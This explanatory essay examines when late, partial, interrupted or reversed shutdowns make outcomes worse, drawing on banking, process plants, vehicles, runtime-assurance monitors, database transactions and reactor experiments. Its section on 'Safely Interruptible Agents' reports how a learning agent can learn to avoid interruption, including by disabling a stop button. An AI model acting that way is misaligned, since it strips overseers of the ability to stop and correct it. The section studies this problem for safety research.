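# Whether late or partial intervention in an automated shutdown can make the outcome worse

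## What it means for an intervention to make things worse

Most automated machinery has some way to stop it, such as an emergency button, an automatic shutdown, or a person with the authority to take over. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but it takes time and often involves several steps. If the stop comes too late, or if only some of the steps happen, the process can end up in a worse state than if nobody had intervened. The problem comes up in chemical plants, aircraft, bank computers and driverless cars, and more recently in AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

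A bank transfer is about the simplest case. The payer's balance goes down, then the payee's balance goes up. If a connection drops between the two steps, the money has left one account without reaching the other. The payer would have been better off if the transfer had either finished or never started. This happens often enough that India's central bank has set compensation for it. The Reserve Bank of India's *Harmonisation of Turn Around Time (TAT) and customer compensation for failed transactions* (2019) requires a bank that cannot credit a transfer on UPI, the country's instant-payment system, to return the money by the next day at the latest. If the money is still in neither account after that, the bank must pay the customer ₹100 for each day of delay, even if the customer hasn't complained.

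Databases can avoid this problem by discarding unfinished work before anyone else sees it. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, describes how to group the steps of a transfer so that "either all these updates happen, or none of them happen". A plant or a vehicle can't undo its physical steps in this way. For example, an aircraft that begins to brake and then abandons the stop can't recover the runway it has already used.

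### The basic terms

A protective action is the whole sequence of steps by which a safety system brings a process to a safe state. For example, if a pump overfills a storage tank, a sensor registers the high level, and a controller stops the pump and closes the inlet valve. (Overfilling is a common example in the industry, and PI Process Instrumentation's *Glossary of Terms* uses it too.) A 1971 standard for nuclear power stations, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes (NRC (1999)), covers the "initiation and completion of the protective action", so starting the action is not enough.

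A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without causing the harm that the stop should prevent. Turning everything off does not always produce one. *Understanding the Safe State of SIF*, a guide to automatic safety functions from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, recommends defining a tank's safe state as "no overflow from the tank" rather than "pump stopped, valve closed", partly because a closed valve can build up pressure somewhere else. Some processes are safe only while something keeps running, such as a reactor that needs cooling water. Others have to pass through several conditions before reaching the final safe one, as Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* points out. The University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes*, a guide to autonomous systems, likewise treats handing control back to a human operator as the safest response to some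 changes and an unsafe response to others.

A monitor is a component that watches a system and can trigger a stop or an override. In the tank, it is the level sensor and the logic that reads it. An interlock is a device or rule that permits an action only when stated conditions hold. In the tank, it keeps the pump from starting while the tank is full. The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the example of a switch that prevents equipment from operating when a hazard exists. *Control systems*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists both functions: detecting the onset of a hazard and ending it, as a monitor does, and preventing automatic or manual actions that might start one, as an interlock does.

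An override is a command, from a person or another system, that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing. An operator who switches the pump to manual and keeps it running has overridden the automatic stop. People in the process industry often use the word more narrowly to mean disabling all or part of a safety function, as The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* does. In the broader sense, an override can also prevent harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a braking system in which the pilots normally leave the brakes to an automatic controller but may be able to bypass it in an emergency and brake by hand.

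The point of no return is the last moment at which a given stop can still succeed. Suppose the tank takes in 1,000 litres a minute and the valve needs two minutes to close. The stop is sure to prevent a spill only if it begins while the tank has room for 2,000 litres, or somewhat less if the flow falls as the valve closes. With a valve that closes in thirty seconds, 500 litres of room would be enough. So the point of no return depends on both the stop and the process. In aviation, this point is called V1, the speed during takeoff beyond which a crew can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway.

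### Four faults

An intervention is late when it begins after the bad outcome can no longer be prevented. For example, a stuck sensor might delay a tank's shutdown sequence until it is too late to prevent an overflow. The tank then overflows even though the pump stops and the valve closes correctly.

An intervention can also be partial, meaning that it carries out, or undoes, only some of the steps that a safe state requires. Training slides on the website of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) give an example in which a computer closes the cooling-water valve of a chemical reactor while the catalyst valve is still open. Closing both valves may be part of a proper shutdown, but closing only the water valve leaves the reaction going without cooling. A controller can easily miss this if it assumes that its commands have been carried out. NASA warns in its software handbook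 that assuming the conditions before and after a change of state, rather than checking them, can lead to hazardous situations.

Someone can also interrupt an automatic stop partway through. For example, an operator might see the pump stop, take it for a false alarm and press "cancel" while the inlet valve is half closed. The steps already taken remain in place and the rest never happen. Plants that keep old manual controls alongside newer automatic ones give operators many opportunities to do this. According to the French accident database ARIA (2011), plants keep the manual controls for maintenance, shutdown and start-up, and past accidents show that combining the two is "not without risk".

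Finally, an operator can reverse a stop before it is complete, cancelling the remaining steps and restarting the pump. If the valve has already closed, the pump pushes against it. The pump starts in a second but the valve takes two minutes to open, so the plant does not return directly to its earlier state. For a while it is in a condition that occurs in neither normal running nor the shutdown.

An interrupted stop and a stop that failed halfway can leave a plant looking the same, but they call for different remedies. A jammed valve needs repair, whereas an operator's decision to cancel raises the question of whether the cancel button should work at all while a stop is in progress.

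Engineers already have a standard list of this kind. It belongs to STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards by looking at who or what controls a process and how those controls might fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI. In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that a command can be unsafe in four ways:

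- nobody gives it, and its absence leads to a hazard
- someone gives it, and that leads to a hazard
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

They claim that these categories are provably complete, with subcategories for commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. A late stop fits directly into their list, but the other faults have to be restated as commands, because the STPA list classifies commands and the four faults classify what happened to the stop. A partial stop may be a missing command (nobody closed the catalyst valve), a command that was too weak, or one that ended too soon. A reversal is a new command, such as "start the pump", given in a context that makes it dangerous. The category can also depend on how a command is defined. Brakes that release early count as "stopped too soon" if braking is one continuous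 command, and as "too early" if "stop braking" is a separate command.

### Three baselines

The handbook's example of automatic aircraft brakes also shows that calling an action unsafe is different from saying it makes the outcome worse. Leveson and Thomas classify both not braking after landing and braking too late after touchdown as unsafe, and link them to the same hazard, because in either case the aircraft may not slow down enough. Braking late is still better than not braking at all, so a pilot who is late on the brakes should still use them.

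In another entry from the same analysis, the intervention itself creates the danger because the brakes come on during a normal takeoff. If this happens just after V1, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, when it would have taken off had the brakes stayed off.

STPA lists both as things to prevent, which is right for a worst-case method meant to identify behaviour that designers should rule out. It does not rank a bad stop against the alternatives. Ranking them requires a baseline, the course of events with which the intervention is compared. Three baselines are in common use, and people often switch between them without noticing.

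No intervention means that neither a person nor a safety system stops any part of the process. A full and timely intervention means that the protective action begins before the point of no return and completes every step. Automation left to finish means that the automation completes whatever it was doing when someone stepped in.

In the bank transfer, not intervening meant letting the automation finish, because the automation was making the transfer. An automatic shutdown is itself an intervention, because the automation is stopping the plant. So "it would have been better if nobody had intervened" can mean either that the operator should have left the shutdown alone or that there should have been no shutdown.

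Whether an intervention made things worse can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the payee of the half-finished transfer is a swindler. Interrupting the transfer is better for the payer than not intervening, because the money is on its way back instead of in the swindler's account. But it is worse than stopping the transfer before the money left.

The tank example, with invented figures, shows all three at once. If nothing had stopped the pump, 10,000 litres would have spilled. A full stop in time would have prevented any spill. The sensor was slow, so 1,000 litres would have spilled even if the automatic stop had been left to finish. But the operator interrupted it with the valve half closed, and 4,000 litres had spilled by the time a colleague shut the valve by hand.

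| Baseline | Spill under the baseline | Is the actual spill of 4,000 litres worse? |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10,000 litres | No, it is 6,000 litres smaller |
| Full and timely intervention | None | Yes, by 4,000 litres |
| Automation left to finish | 1,000 litres | Yes, by 3,000 litres |

The operator added 3,000 litres to the spill. The company could still truthfully announce that intervention had prevented more than half of the spill, but this would be misleading about the operator, because the comparison with no intervention credits him with what the automation had already done.

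The three comparisons also call for different responses. A late or partial stop nearly always does worse than a perfect one, which is only a reason to make stops faster and more reliable. If a stop does worse than the automation would have done, that is a reason to make people slower to override it. A designer should worry most if a stop does worse than no stop at all, because there may then be a moment after which the system should refuse to stop, or at least finish what it is doing first. Finding that moment requires a model of timing and of how much harm each outcome does.

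Nobody observes the baseline and the intervention in the same event. An experimenter can run the process again without the stop, but an accident investigator usually has to reconstruct what would have happened. A confident "worse than no intervention" therefore deserves more suspicion in an accident report than in a laboratory paper. Each case below includes its baseline.

### Failures of intervention in "Reframing AI Loss of Control"

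*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a preprint by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues dated July 2026, defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They have AI in mind, but the definition also covers thermostats, truck drivers and governments. They argue that reaching a goal requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Deciding to do nothing still counts as a decision, and the loop continues without any action. A lack of intervention can therefore be a considered choice or the result of a breakdown, with the same effect on the process.

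They sort failures of intervention into three main types. The first is breakdown, which can be complete or partial, as when a truck driver brakes and the truck doesn't slow down at all, or not enough. The second is desynchronised action, which comes at the wrong time. A doctor correctly prescribes antibiotics, but they arrive after the infection has spread. A surgeon performs the right operation, but delays in the health system have made it too late to help. Institutions can be late too, as when ambulance crews followed a standard protocol for severe bleeding that had fallen behind best practice with tourniquets. The third is ineffective placement, where the action is sound and punctual but in the wrong place, like a sturdy pillar that holds up the wrong part of a building.

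The medical examples are the useful ones here because nobody in them made a wrong decision. Chin and colleagues distinguish poor judgement by whoever orders a stop from delay in carrying out the order and from delay earlier in the process. Someone may be acting on an indicator that lags behind events, or a commander in a surprise attack may freeze when faced with too many options. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a day cannot keep a room warm, however good its heater is. All of these problems make an intervention late, and a faster stop button would not fix any of them.

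Late stops fit this classification well as desynchronised action, and partial stops fit it well as partial breakdown. Interrupted and reversed stops fit less well because they involve two controllers, each of which may be working properly by its own standards. The closest concept in the paper is what Chin and colleagues call horizontal misalignment, where two parts of a system interfere with each other while serving the same larger goal.

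The classification is conceptual, and its examples illustrate the kinds of failure without showing how often each occurs. Chin and colleagues count an intervention as a failure when it does not achieve its goal, which implicitly compares it with a full and timely one. A patient whose antibiotics came late is probably still better off than one who never got any. The paper covers outright damage mainly through feedback, where an action meant to secure control changes the surroundings and becomes a new disturbance. For example, a sound system with a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker amplifies its own noise until nobody can make out the voice, and switching the amplifier off would be better.

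## Models of timing and completion

A process keeps changing after the decision to stop it. A tank, for example, keeps filling while its valve closes. Intervention is therefore justified only if the expected harm from stopping, given the state the process will have reached when the stop takes effect, is lower than the expected harm from continuing.

### The decision rule

Call the delay d and the state after the delay x(d). An operator should stop the process only if

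E[harm from stopping at x(d)] < E[harm from continuing at x(d)]

Both sides start from x(d) because whatever happens during the delay happens either way.

The state includes levels, speeds and which steps of a protective action have already happened, since a half-closed valve changes what the next command will do. The delay is the total time needed to detect the problem, decide, send the command and move the machinery. All harm must be measured on a single scale, including damage from the stop itself, such as a ruined batch. The baseline is continuing, which includes any shutdown the automation has already begun.

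The E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An average is needed because nobody knows the state exactly. The sensor may be wrong, the delay may be longer than usual, or the stop may work only in part. A state with a one-in-ten chance can dominate the average if stopping there would be disastrous, so it isn't enough to plan for the most likely state.

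Stopping now might pass this test even though stopping a second later would be better. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a paper on robots working near their physical limits, treats the choice of when to switch to recovery control as an optimisation problem. For each candidate moment, the method starts from the state the robot will have reached and compares a short period of recovery control with an equal period under the current controller. It also rules out any switch after the robot's path has left the region where recovery is provable, even if the path later returns to it. The method is very close to the rule above, except that it scores how recoverable the robot is rather than how much harm follows.

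### A car at a level crossing

Suppose a 5-metre-long car approaches a level crossing at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its front bumper is 30 metres from the danger zone, the 10-metre strip in which a train would hit the car. The train arrives in 4 seconds and takes several seconds to pass.

If the driver does nothing, the car has to travel 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 metres before its rear is out of the zone. That takes 2.25 seconds, which leaves 1.75 seconds to spare.

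A car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. If the driver brakes hard at once, at 8 m/s², the car needs 400 ÷ 16 = 25 metres and stops 5 metres short of the zone. So the driver can safely do either.

If the driver brakes just as hard but starts half a second, or 10 metres, later, the car needs 35 metres in all and stops with its front 5 metres inside the zone, one second before the train arrives. If the driver brakes at once but more weakly, at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres and stops 3.3 metres inside. In both cases the driver would have been safe without braking.

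If the train arrives after 2 seconds instead of 4, the ranking changes. At that moment, a car that keeps going is entirely inside the zone, with its front at the far edge. A car that immediately brakes at full strength is still 6 metres short and slowing to a stop.

| Driver's action | Where the car ends up | Train after 4 s | Train after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | Clears the zone after 2.25 s | Safe | Collision |
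| Brakes at once at 8 m/s² | Stops 5 m short | Safe | Safe |
| Brakes at 8 m/s², 10 m later | Stops 5 m inside, unless hit first | Collision | Collision |
| Brakes at once at 6 m/s² | Stops 3.3 m inside, unless hit first | Collision | Collision |

With the early train, late or weak braking still fails, but it is no longer worse than doing nothing, which also fails. It may even help a little, since the car with weak brakes hits the side of the train at about 6 m/s, which is probably better than sitting across the track when the train comes.

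A driver who can't see the train has to use probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the train is early and a 10 per cent chance that the brakes are weak, and that all collisions are equally bad. Continuing leads to a collision if the train is early, and braking at once leads to one if the brakes are weak, so the driver should brake. If the chance of an early train were only 5 per cent, the driver should keep going. A driver who planned only for the most likely arrival time would keep going in both cases.

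All this assumes that the driver decides immediately. Full braking needs 25 metres and the car has 30, so the driver has 5 metres, or a quarter of a second, in which to decide. If the driver takes longer, even half a second, braking is certain to leave the car in the zone, and continuing is better even with a 20 per cent chance of an early train.

Changing one's mind has a deadline as well. Go back to the train that arrives after 4 seconds, and suppose the driver brakes promptly and fully but then lets go of the pedal. If the car then rolls on at whatever speed it still has, a driver who lets go after one second clears the zone about 0.6 seconds before the train. Letting go after a second and a half leaves the car moving at 8 m/s, and the train hits it. The last moment for abandoning the stop comes after about 1.3 seconds of braking. From then on the driver should finish the stop, which would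 have succeeded. (Accelerating hard would move this deadline back a little.)

Traffic engineers have studied a version of this problem at yellow lights since 1960. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a paper on predicting what drivers will do at yellow lights, explains that engineers compare the shortest distance in which a driver can stop comfortably with the longest distance from which the car can still clear the junction. If the stopping distance is longer, a driver between the two distances can do neither, and engineers call that stretch the dilemma zone. At the level crossing, with the train 4 seconds away, the car can clear from as far back as 65 metres and needs 25 metres to stop, so the driver can do either between 25 and 65 metres. With the train 2 seconds away, both distances are 25 metres. Half a second of delay then raises the stopping distance to 35 metres, which creates a dilemma zone from 25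 to 35 metres with the car in the middle of it.

The boundaries also depend on the driver. *VISTA-DZ* cites studies showing that people vary substantially in how hard they brake and how quickly they decide, and that grouping them by age or sex does not explain these differences. A model that assumes one standard driver will misplace the zone for many real drivers.

### Recoverable states and the Simplex architecture

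A machine that has to act within a fraction of a second may have no time to compare expected harms, so engineers often do part of the work in advance. They find the states from which a backup can still succeed and make sure the machine switches to the backup before it leaves those states.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the states that currently satisfy the safety rules the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller part of the constraint set in which a given controller can keep the system indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the rule "don't hit the wall", but it is outside the safe set because no braking can prevent the crash. Whether a state is safe by this definition depends on the controller, so a car with better brakes has a larger safe set on the same road.

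In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. The command was correct, but the unconscious student could not carry it out. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue depended on the system being able to both detect the danger and fly the recovery while the aircraft was still high enough.

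The Simplex architecture is a general design for such systems. It pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple backup that they can. A monitor, usually called the decision module, hands control to the backup when necessary. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

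Sha also explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast program that may contain mistakes runs first, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list. This works because a bad attempt loses only time and leaves the original list intact. A flight controller has no original state to return to, and often nobody can tell whether a command is correct before the aircraft carries it out. The monitor therefore makes an easier check, and rejects the command if the backup might not be able to control the aircraft afterward.

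The recoverable set is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definition: if the backup takes over in any of these states, every later state is also in the set. At the level crossing, where the backup is full braking, a car travelling at 20 m/s is recoverable if it is at least 25 metres from the zone.

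This figure assumes the brakes act instantly. The car travels at full speed during any delay, so each tenth of a second adds 2 metres. Weaker brakes increase the braking distance.

| Delay before the brakes act | Distance needed at 8 m/s² | Distance needed at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 33 m |
| 0.25 s | 30 m | 38 m |
| 0.5 s | 35 m | 43 m |
| 1 s | 45 m | 53 m |

At 30 metres, the car can stop in time only with full brakes and a delay of at most a quarter of a second. The road and speed are the same in every row, but most of the states that are recoverable with perfect equipment become unrecoverable when the equipment is slow.

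Detection takes time because a monitor checks the state at intervals. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, allows for this delay by switching to the backup when the robot could leave the safe region in less than two checking intervals. If the robot enters this condition just after a check, the next check still comes at least one interval before it could leave the safe region. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and checked every tenth of a second covers 4 metres in two intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a similar method, in which designers shrink the set of states treated as recoverable by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts.

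A larger margin makes the backup take over more often when it does not need to. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier variant in which the backup passes some information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary switches. In *SOTER*, the main controller regains control only in a smaller, safer region well inside the boundary. Widening that region lets the main controller run more of the time, but the robot may then switch back and forth between the two controllers.

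Checking whether the process is still recoverable also takes time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews several ways to do this. Some monitors check only one control period ahead, which is quick, but the guarantee is only as accurate as the mathematical model it relies on. Others check a whole sequence of commands while the machine is running and keep a stored safe sequence to use if the check doesn't finish in time.

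Computer proofs can show exactly how much time a backup needs. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) tested whether a cautious safety controller could always bring a vehicle at a pedestrian crossing back to a lower level of risk. In one scenario, recovery was guaranteed within five time steps but not within four. When the model included a pedestrian sensor with fault rates of 33 or 50 per cent, recovery was no longer guaranteed. Some scenarios became provable with stronger deceleration, but this required a more aggressive controller.

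These results hold only as far as the model matches the machine. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the standard guarantee requires both the backup and the decision module to work correctly, because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Physical damage is harder to handle. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, so a backup designed for the intact system may not work on the damaged one. For example, if a car's brakes have weakened from 8 to 6 m/s², a monitor that still assumes a stopping distance of 25 metres will switch to the backup 8 metres too late. Calculating with the worst brakes the car is likely to have would be safer, but would cause some unnecessary stops.

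### Transactions and half-completed work

The effect of intervening depends mainly on position and speed for a car, and on which steps have already happened for a bank transfer or travel booking. Computer scientists have had a theory of such half-completed work since at least the 1970s, based on the transaction, a group of steps that belong together.

PostgreSQL's all-or-nothing guarantee is called atomicity. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes how a database can achieve it by keeping a log. Before the steps become final, the database records enough to reverse each one, and if something goes wrong, it works back through the log to undo them. Gray compares the log to the thread that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth and notes that following it back did not bring the Minotaur back to life, which suggests that a log cannot undo every action.

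Gray sorts actions by whether an abort must undo them and whether it can. An abort can ignore a change to a temporary file, but it must undo a change to an account balance, which a database can do. It can't take back banknotes that a cash machine has paid out or reverse the movement of an aircraft's wing surfaces. Gray calls these real actions. His solution is for the computer to keep a list of them and carry them out only when the transaction commits, after which it can no longer be aborted. An abort before then leaves no effects in the outside world, so it can't make anything worse. The method is of little use at the level crossing, because a car can't brake provisionally.

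Commitment is harder when several computers take part. Suppose a transfer involves two banks, each with its own database. The standard procedure is two-phase commit, which Gray compares to a wedding. A coordinator, like the minister, first asks each bank whether it is ready. A bank that answers yes gives up its right to back out. The coordinator tells the banks to commit if both say yes, and cancels the transfer if either says no.

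The weak point is the time between a bank's "yes" and the coordinator's decision. A bank that loses its connection before answering can cancel the transaction. If the connection fails after the bank says "yes", the bank is in doubt and, according to Teradata's guidance for its database users, can't act unilaterally. Other customers may have to wait. Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions* explains that the data stays locked for both reading and writing until the transaction is resolved, because the database can't determine which version to show.

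No commit procedure removes this problem completely. The University of Washington's *The Bad News Theorems* lists the results that a communications failure can leave a participant waiting under any commit procedure, and that no procedure can guarantee that a crashed participant will be able to decide correctly on its own when it restarts.

Some systems therefore let a participant stop waiting. According to Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes*, a participant that has promised to commit may then decide for itself whether to commit or cancel, and must record its choice. This does no harm if the choice matches the coordinator's decision. But if the payee's bank cancels while the payer's bank commits, the transfer stays half finished, which the procedure was meant to prevent. Without the intervention, the transfer would have completed once the connection came back. Intervening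 can still be right if the wait is doing enough damage, but the bank has to guess what the coordinator decided.

Locking data is tolerable for a second but not for a day. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, in which each step becomes final as soon as it is done. In one of their examples, a customer books seats on several flights and pauses to think after each. The airline shouldn't have to block others from booking the first flight in the meantime, but it also shouldn't leave the customer with only three seats out of five because a computer crashed.

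Each step T of a saga therefore comes with a compensating action C, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one that cannot be erased. For a booking, it is a cancellation. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which every step completes
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, in which the saga stops after step j and the system compensates for each completed step, starting with the latest

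A saga that stops partway can also go forward instead of back. The system saves the program's state at certain points, and after a crash it restarts from the last saved point and carries out the missing steps. If the saga never has to go back, it needs no compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for jobs such as calculating the interest on every account in a bank. The approach depends on every step eventually succeeding if retried enough times.

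Compensation can fail most simply because an action cannot be undone, as in Garcia-Molina and Salem's example of a transaction that fires a missile. Other actions can be only partly undone. Someone who has posted a letter can send another to explain the mistake, but the recipient has still read the first.

The compensating action may also fail. It might need a file that no longer exists, or it might contain a programming error, in which case running it again will produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem say that the system can then neither cancel the step nor complete the job. They suggest writing a second version of the action by a different method, or calling in a programmer, which they admit is not elegant. Gray had similarly written in 1981 that, if all else fails, the compensating transaction might just send a message telling a human that it can't handle the problem.

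A third difficulty is that other people can see and use the results of a saga before it has finished. If a customer books a seat and later cancels, the airline can't restore the old number of free seats, because others may have booked in the meantime. It has to add one seat to the current number. Decisions are harder to undo. If a manager approves a loan because of a payment, and the bank later reverses that payment, the loan remains approved. According to Korth's *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a database that tries to erase such effects completely has to abort every transaction that read the data, then every transaction that read those transactions' results, and the number can grow out of control.

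Good design can make the unfinished state less harmful. If a saga takes money out of one account and pays it into another two steps later, an auditor who looks in between will find money missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend recording that money in the database as in transit. The books then balance, and nothing is lost if the saga stops before the transfer is finished.

The decision rule also applies to sagas. Suppose four of the five seats are booked when someone wants to stop, and each booking or cancellation has a 99 per cent chance of working. Cancelling all four then succeeds about 96 per cent of the time, while booking the last seat succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The system should finish if the customer still wants the trip, but if the trip would be a disaster, it should cancel and accept the higher risk of a stray booking. It also helps to put any irreversible step last.

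### What "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves

A machine that learns from experience might also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this possibility in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong worried that an agent might learn to avoid interruption, for example by disabling the stop button, if it loses reward whenever someone presses the button.

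In the paper's main example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and carry it in. Because the robot learns to treat these shutdowns as part of the task, it stays indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

For example, an agent may have two actions to choose from. The first earns 1 point at each step but leads to a state where a human may force the agent to take an action worth nothing. The second earns 0.9 points at each step and avoids that state. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before it, so without interruptions the first action is worth 2 points in total and the second 1.8. If the human interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account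 will then always choose the second action, and the human never gets to interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if this bias disappears in the long run, so that it eventually chooses as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property. It rates an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, whatever the agent does next, so a forced action doesn't lower the rating of the step before it. Sarsa, a related method, isn't safely interruptible because it uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is forced. It becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the agent would have chosen for itself. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer, that can learn in any computable,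 deterministic environment.

The proofs establish almost nothing about the state in which an interruption leaves the world. An interruption in this framework makes the agent temporarily follow different instructions, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping all motion. The definition of safe interruptibility has to hold for any such instructions, good or bad, and stopping all motion would be dangerous on a level crossing even though it is fine at a cliff.

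The measure of success also leaves out any damage caused by interruptions. It compares the agent with an ideal one that starts from the same history, including all the interruptions so far. If an interruption has wrecked the warehouse, both agents start from a wrecked warehouse, and the agent passes if it does as well as possible from there.

For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite time, so they do not cover permanent damage. A Q-learning car whose interruption mechanism braked too weakly at level crossings would qualify as safely interruptible, provided that someone repaired it after each collision and put it back on the road.

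The framework allows a stop to come late. An agent that always obeyed interruptions might never explore enough to learn its task, so Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore some of them at first. The chance that a press of the button works rises slowly towards certainty. On the schedule they use for the idealised agent, about 7 per cent of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. The definition also requires a new random draw at every step. Taken literally, a protective action of ten steps would at that point have only about a 47 per cent chance of running from start to finish without the agent's own choices taking over at some step. A real stop button would need to latch, so that one press held for the whole sequence.

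The proofs are about learning, so none of this is a flaw in them. Orseau and Armstrong briefly discuss preparing for interruptions in their conclusion. If an agent knows it will be interrupted every night at two o'clock, they want it to prepare its current tasks so that the interruption harms them as little as possible. They think this "may require a completely different solution".

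## Reactor experiments with late or insufficient cooling water

Cooling water can do harm if it reaches a reactor core after the core has overheated. The water turns to steam, which reacts with the hot metal and releases hydrogen and more heat. Researchers have tested this on bundles of fuel rods since the 1980s, so the evidence includes measured temperatures and amounts of hydrogen as well as calculations.

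### How water can heat a core

Most water-cooled reactors hold their fuel in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so the core still needs water. If the water level falls below the tops of the fuel rods, steam surrounds the exposed parts and they grow hotter.

Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam and leaves hydrogen:

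Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up. From around 1,200 °C (about 1,470 K), it can raise the temperature by itself. It slows as a protective layer of oxide builds up on the metal, or when the core has almost boiled dry and produces little steam. A comparison of several experiments, *Hydrogen generation behavior in the LOFT FP-2 and other experiments*, found no apparent limit on the reaction other than the steam supply and the known reaction rate.

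Water pumped in from below boils on the lower rods, which ends the shortage of steam. The steam reaches the hottest part of the core before the water does. It carries heat away, but it also reacts with the cladding. If the reaction produces heat faster than the steam removes it, the temperature climbs, and at about 2,030 K the remaining metal melts. Molten metal can run out of its oxide shell, which gives the steam a fresh surface to react with.

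*Hydrogen Generation in Reflooding Experiments with LWR-Type Rod Bundles (QUENCH Program)* reports that the extra hydrogen appeared in tests where part of the bundle had melted. Whether the experimenters cooled the rods with water or steam made little difference. When the QUENCH tests in Karlsruhe, Germany, began, researchers suspected that the extra hydrogen came from cracks. Hofmann, Hering and colleagues (1998), in *QUENCH-01 Experimental and Calculational Results*, described the working assumption that cold water cracks the brittle cladding and exposes new metal. Later tests showed that the crack edges produce only a few per cent of the hydrogen.

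### The QUENCH facility

The laboratory in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), had run 21 of these tests by 2019, according to *25 years QUENCH program* (Stuckert, Große and Steinbrück, 2019). Each bundle has 21 to 31 imitation fuel rods about 2.5 metres long. In most tests the cladding is the same as in a power station, but zirconium oxide pellets replace the uranium and electric heaters inside most of the rods replace the nuclear heat.

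In a typical test, the experimenters first heat the bundle in steam and argon to grow an oxide layer. They then raise the power until the hottest rods reach a chosen temperature, and pump in water from below. They mainly vary that temperature, the water flow and the oxide thickness. Some tests also change the cladding alloy, add control-rod material or let in air. Thermocouples record the temperature at 17 heights, and a mass spectrometer measures the hydrogen in the outgoing gas. The experimenters can also pull out a spare rod just before flooding to see how much of it has oxidised.

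### QUENCH-11

In December 2005 the team tested late flooding with a reduced flow of water. They filled the bundle with water and let it boil away from the top down (Hering, Groudev and colleagues, 2007, *Results of Boil-off Experiment QUENCH-11*). When the hottest point reached 2,040 K, they began flooding at 18 grams per second, compared with the usual 50 or so.

Below 800 millimetres, the rods cooled steadily. Higher up, the temperature passed 2,300 K, even though the team had reduced the heating. About a minute after the pump started, rods failed, the metal casing around the bundle broke, and hydrogen production rose to almost 0.8 grams per second. The test produced 141 grams of hydrogen, 132 grams of it during flooding.

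The reaction releases roughly 600 kilojoules per mole of zirconium, so the peak rate of hydrogen production corresponds to more than 100 kilowatts of heat. By then the team had reduced the heaters to 3.9 kilowatts or was about to. Producing the 132 grams of hydrogen took only about 1.2 kilograms of steam, which the pump's flow of 18 grams per second could provide in a little over a minute. That flow was therefore plenty to supply the reaction but too little to cool the top of the bundle quickly.

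The hydrogen total is fairly reliable, even though the mass spectrometer can be off by 30 per cent during flooding and a second instrument measured only 114 grams. When the team cut up the bundle and calculated the hydrogen from the oxide, they got 143 grams.

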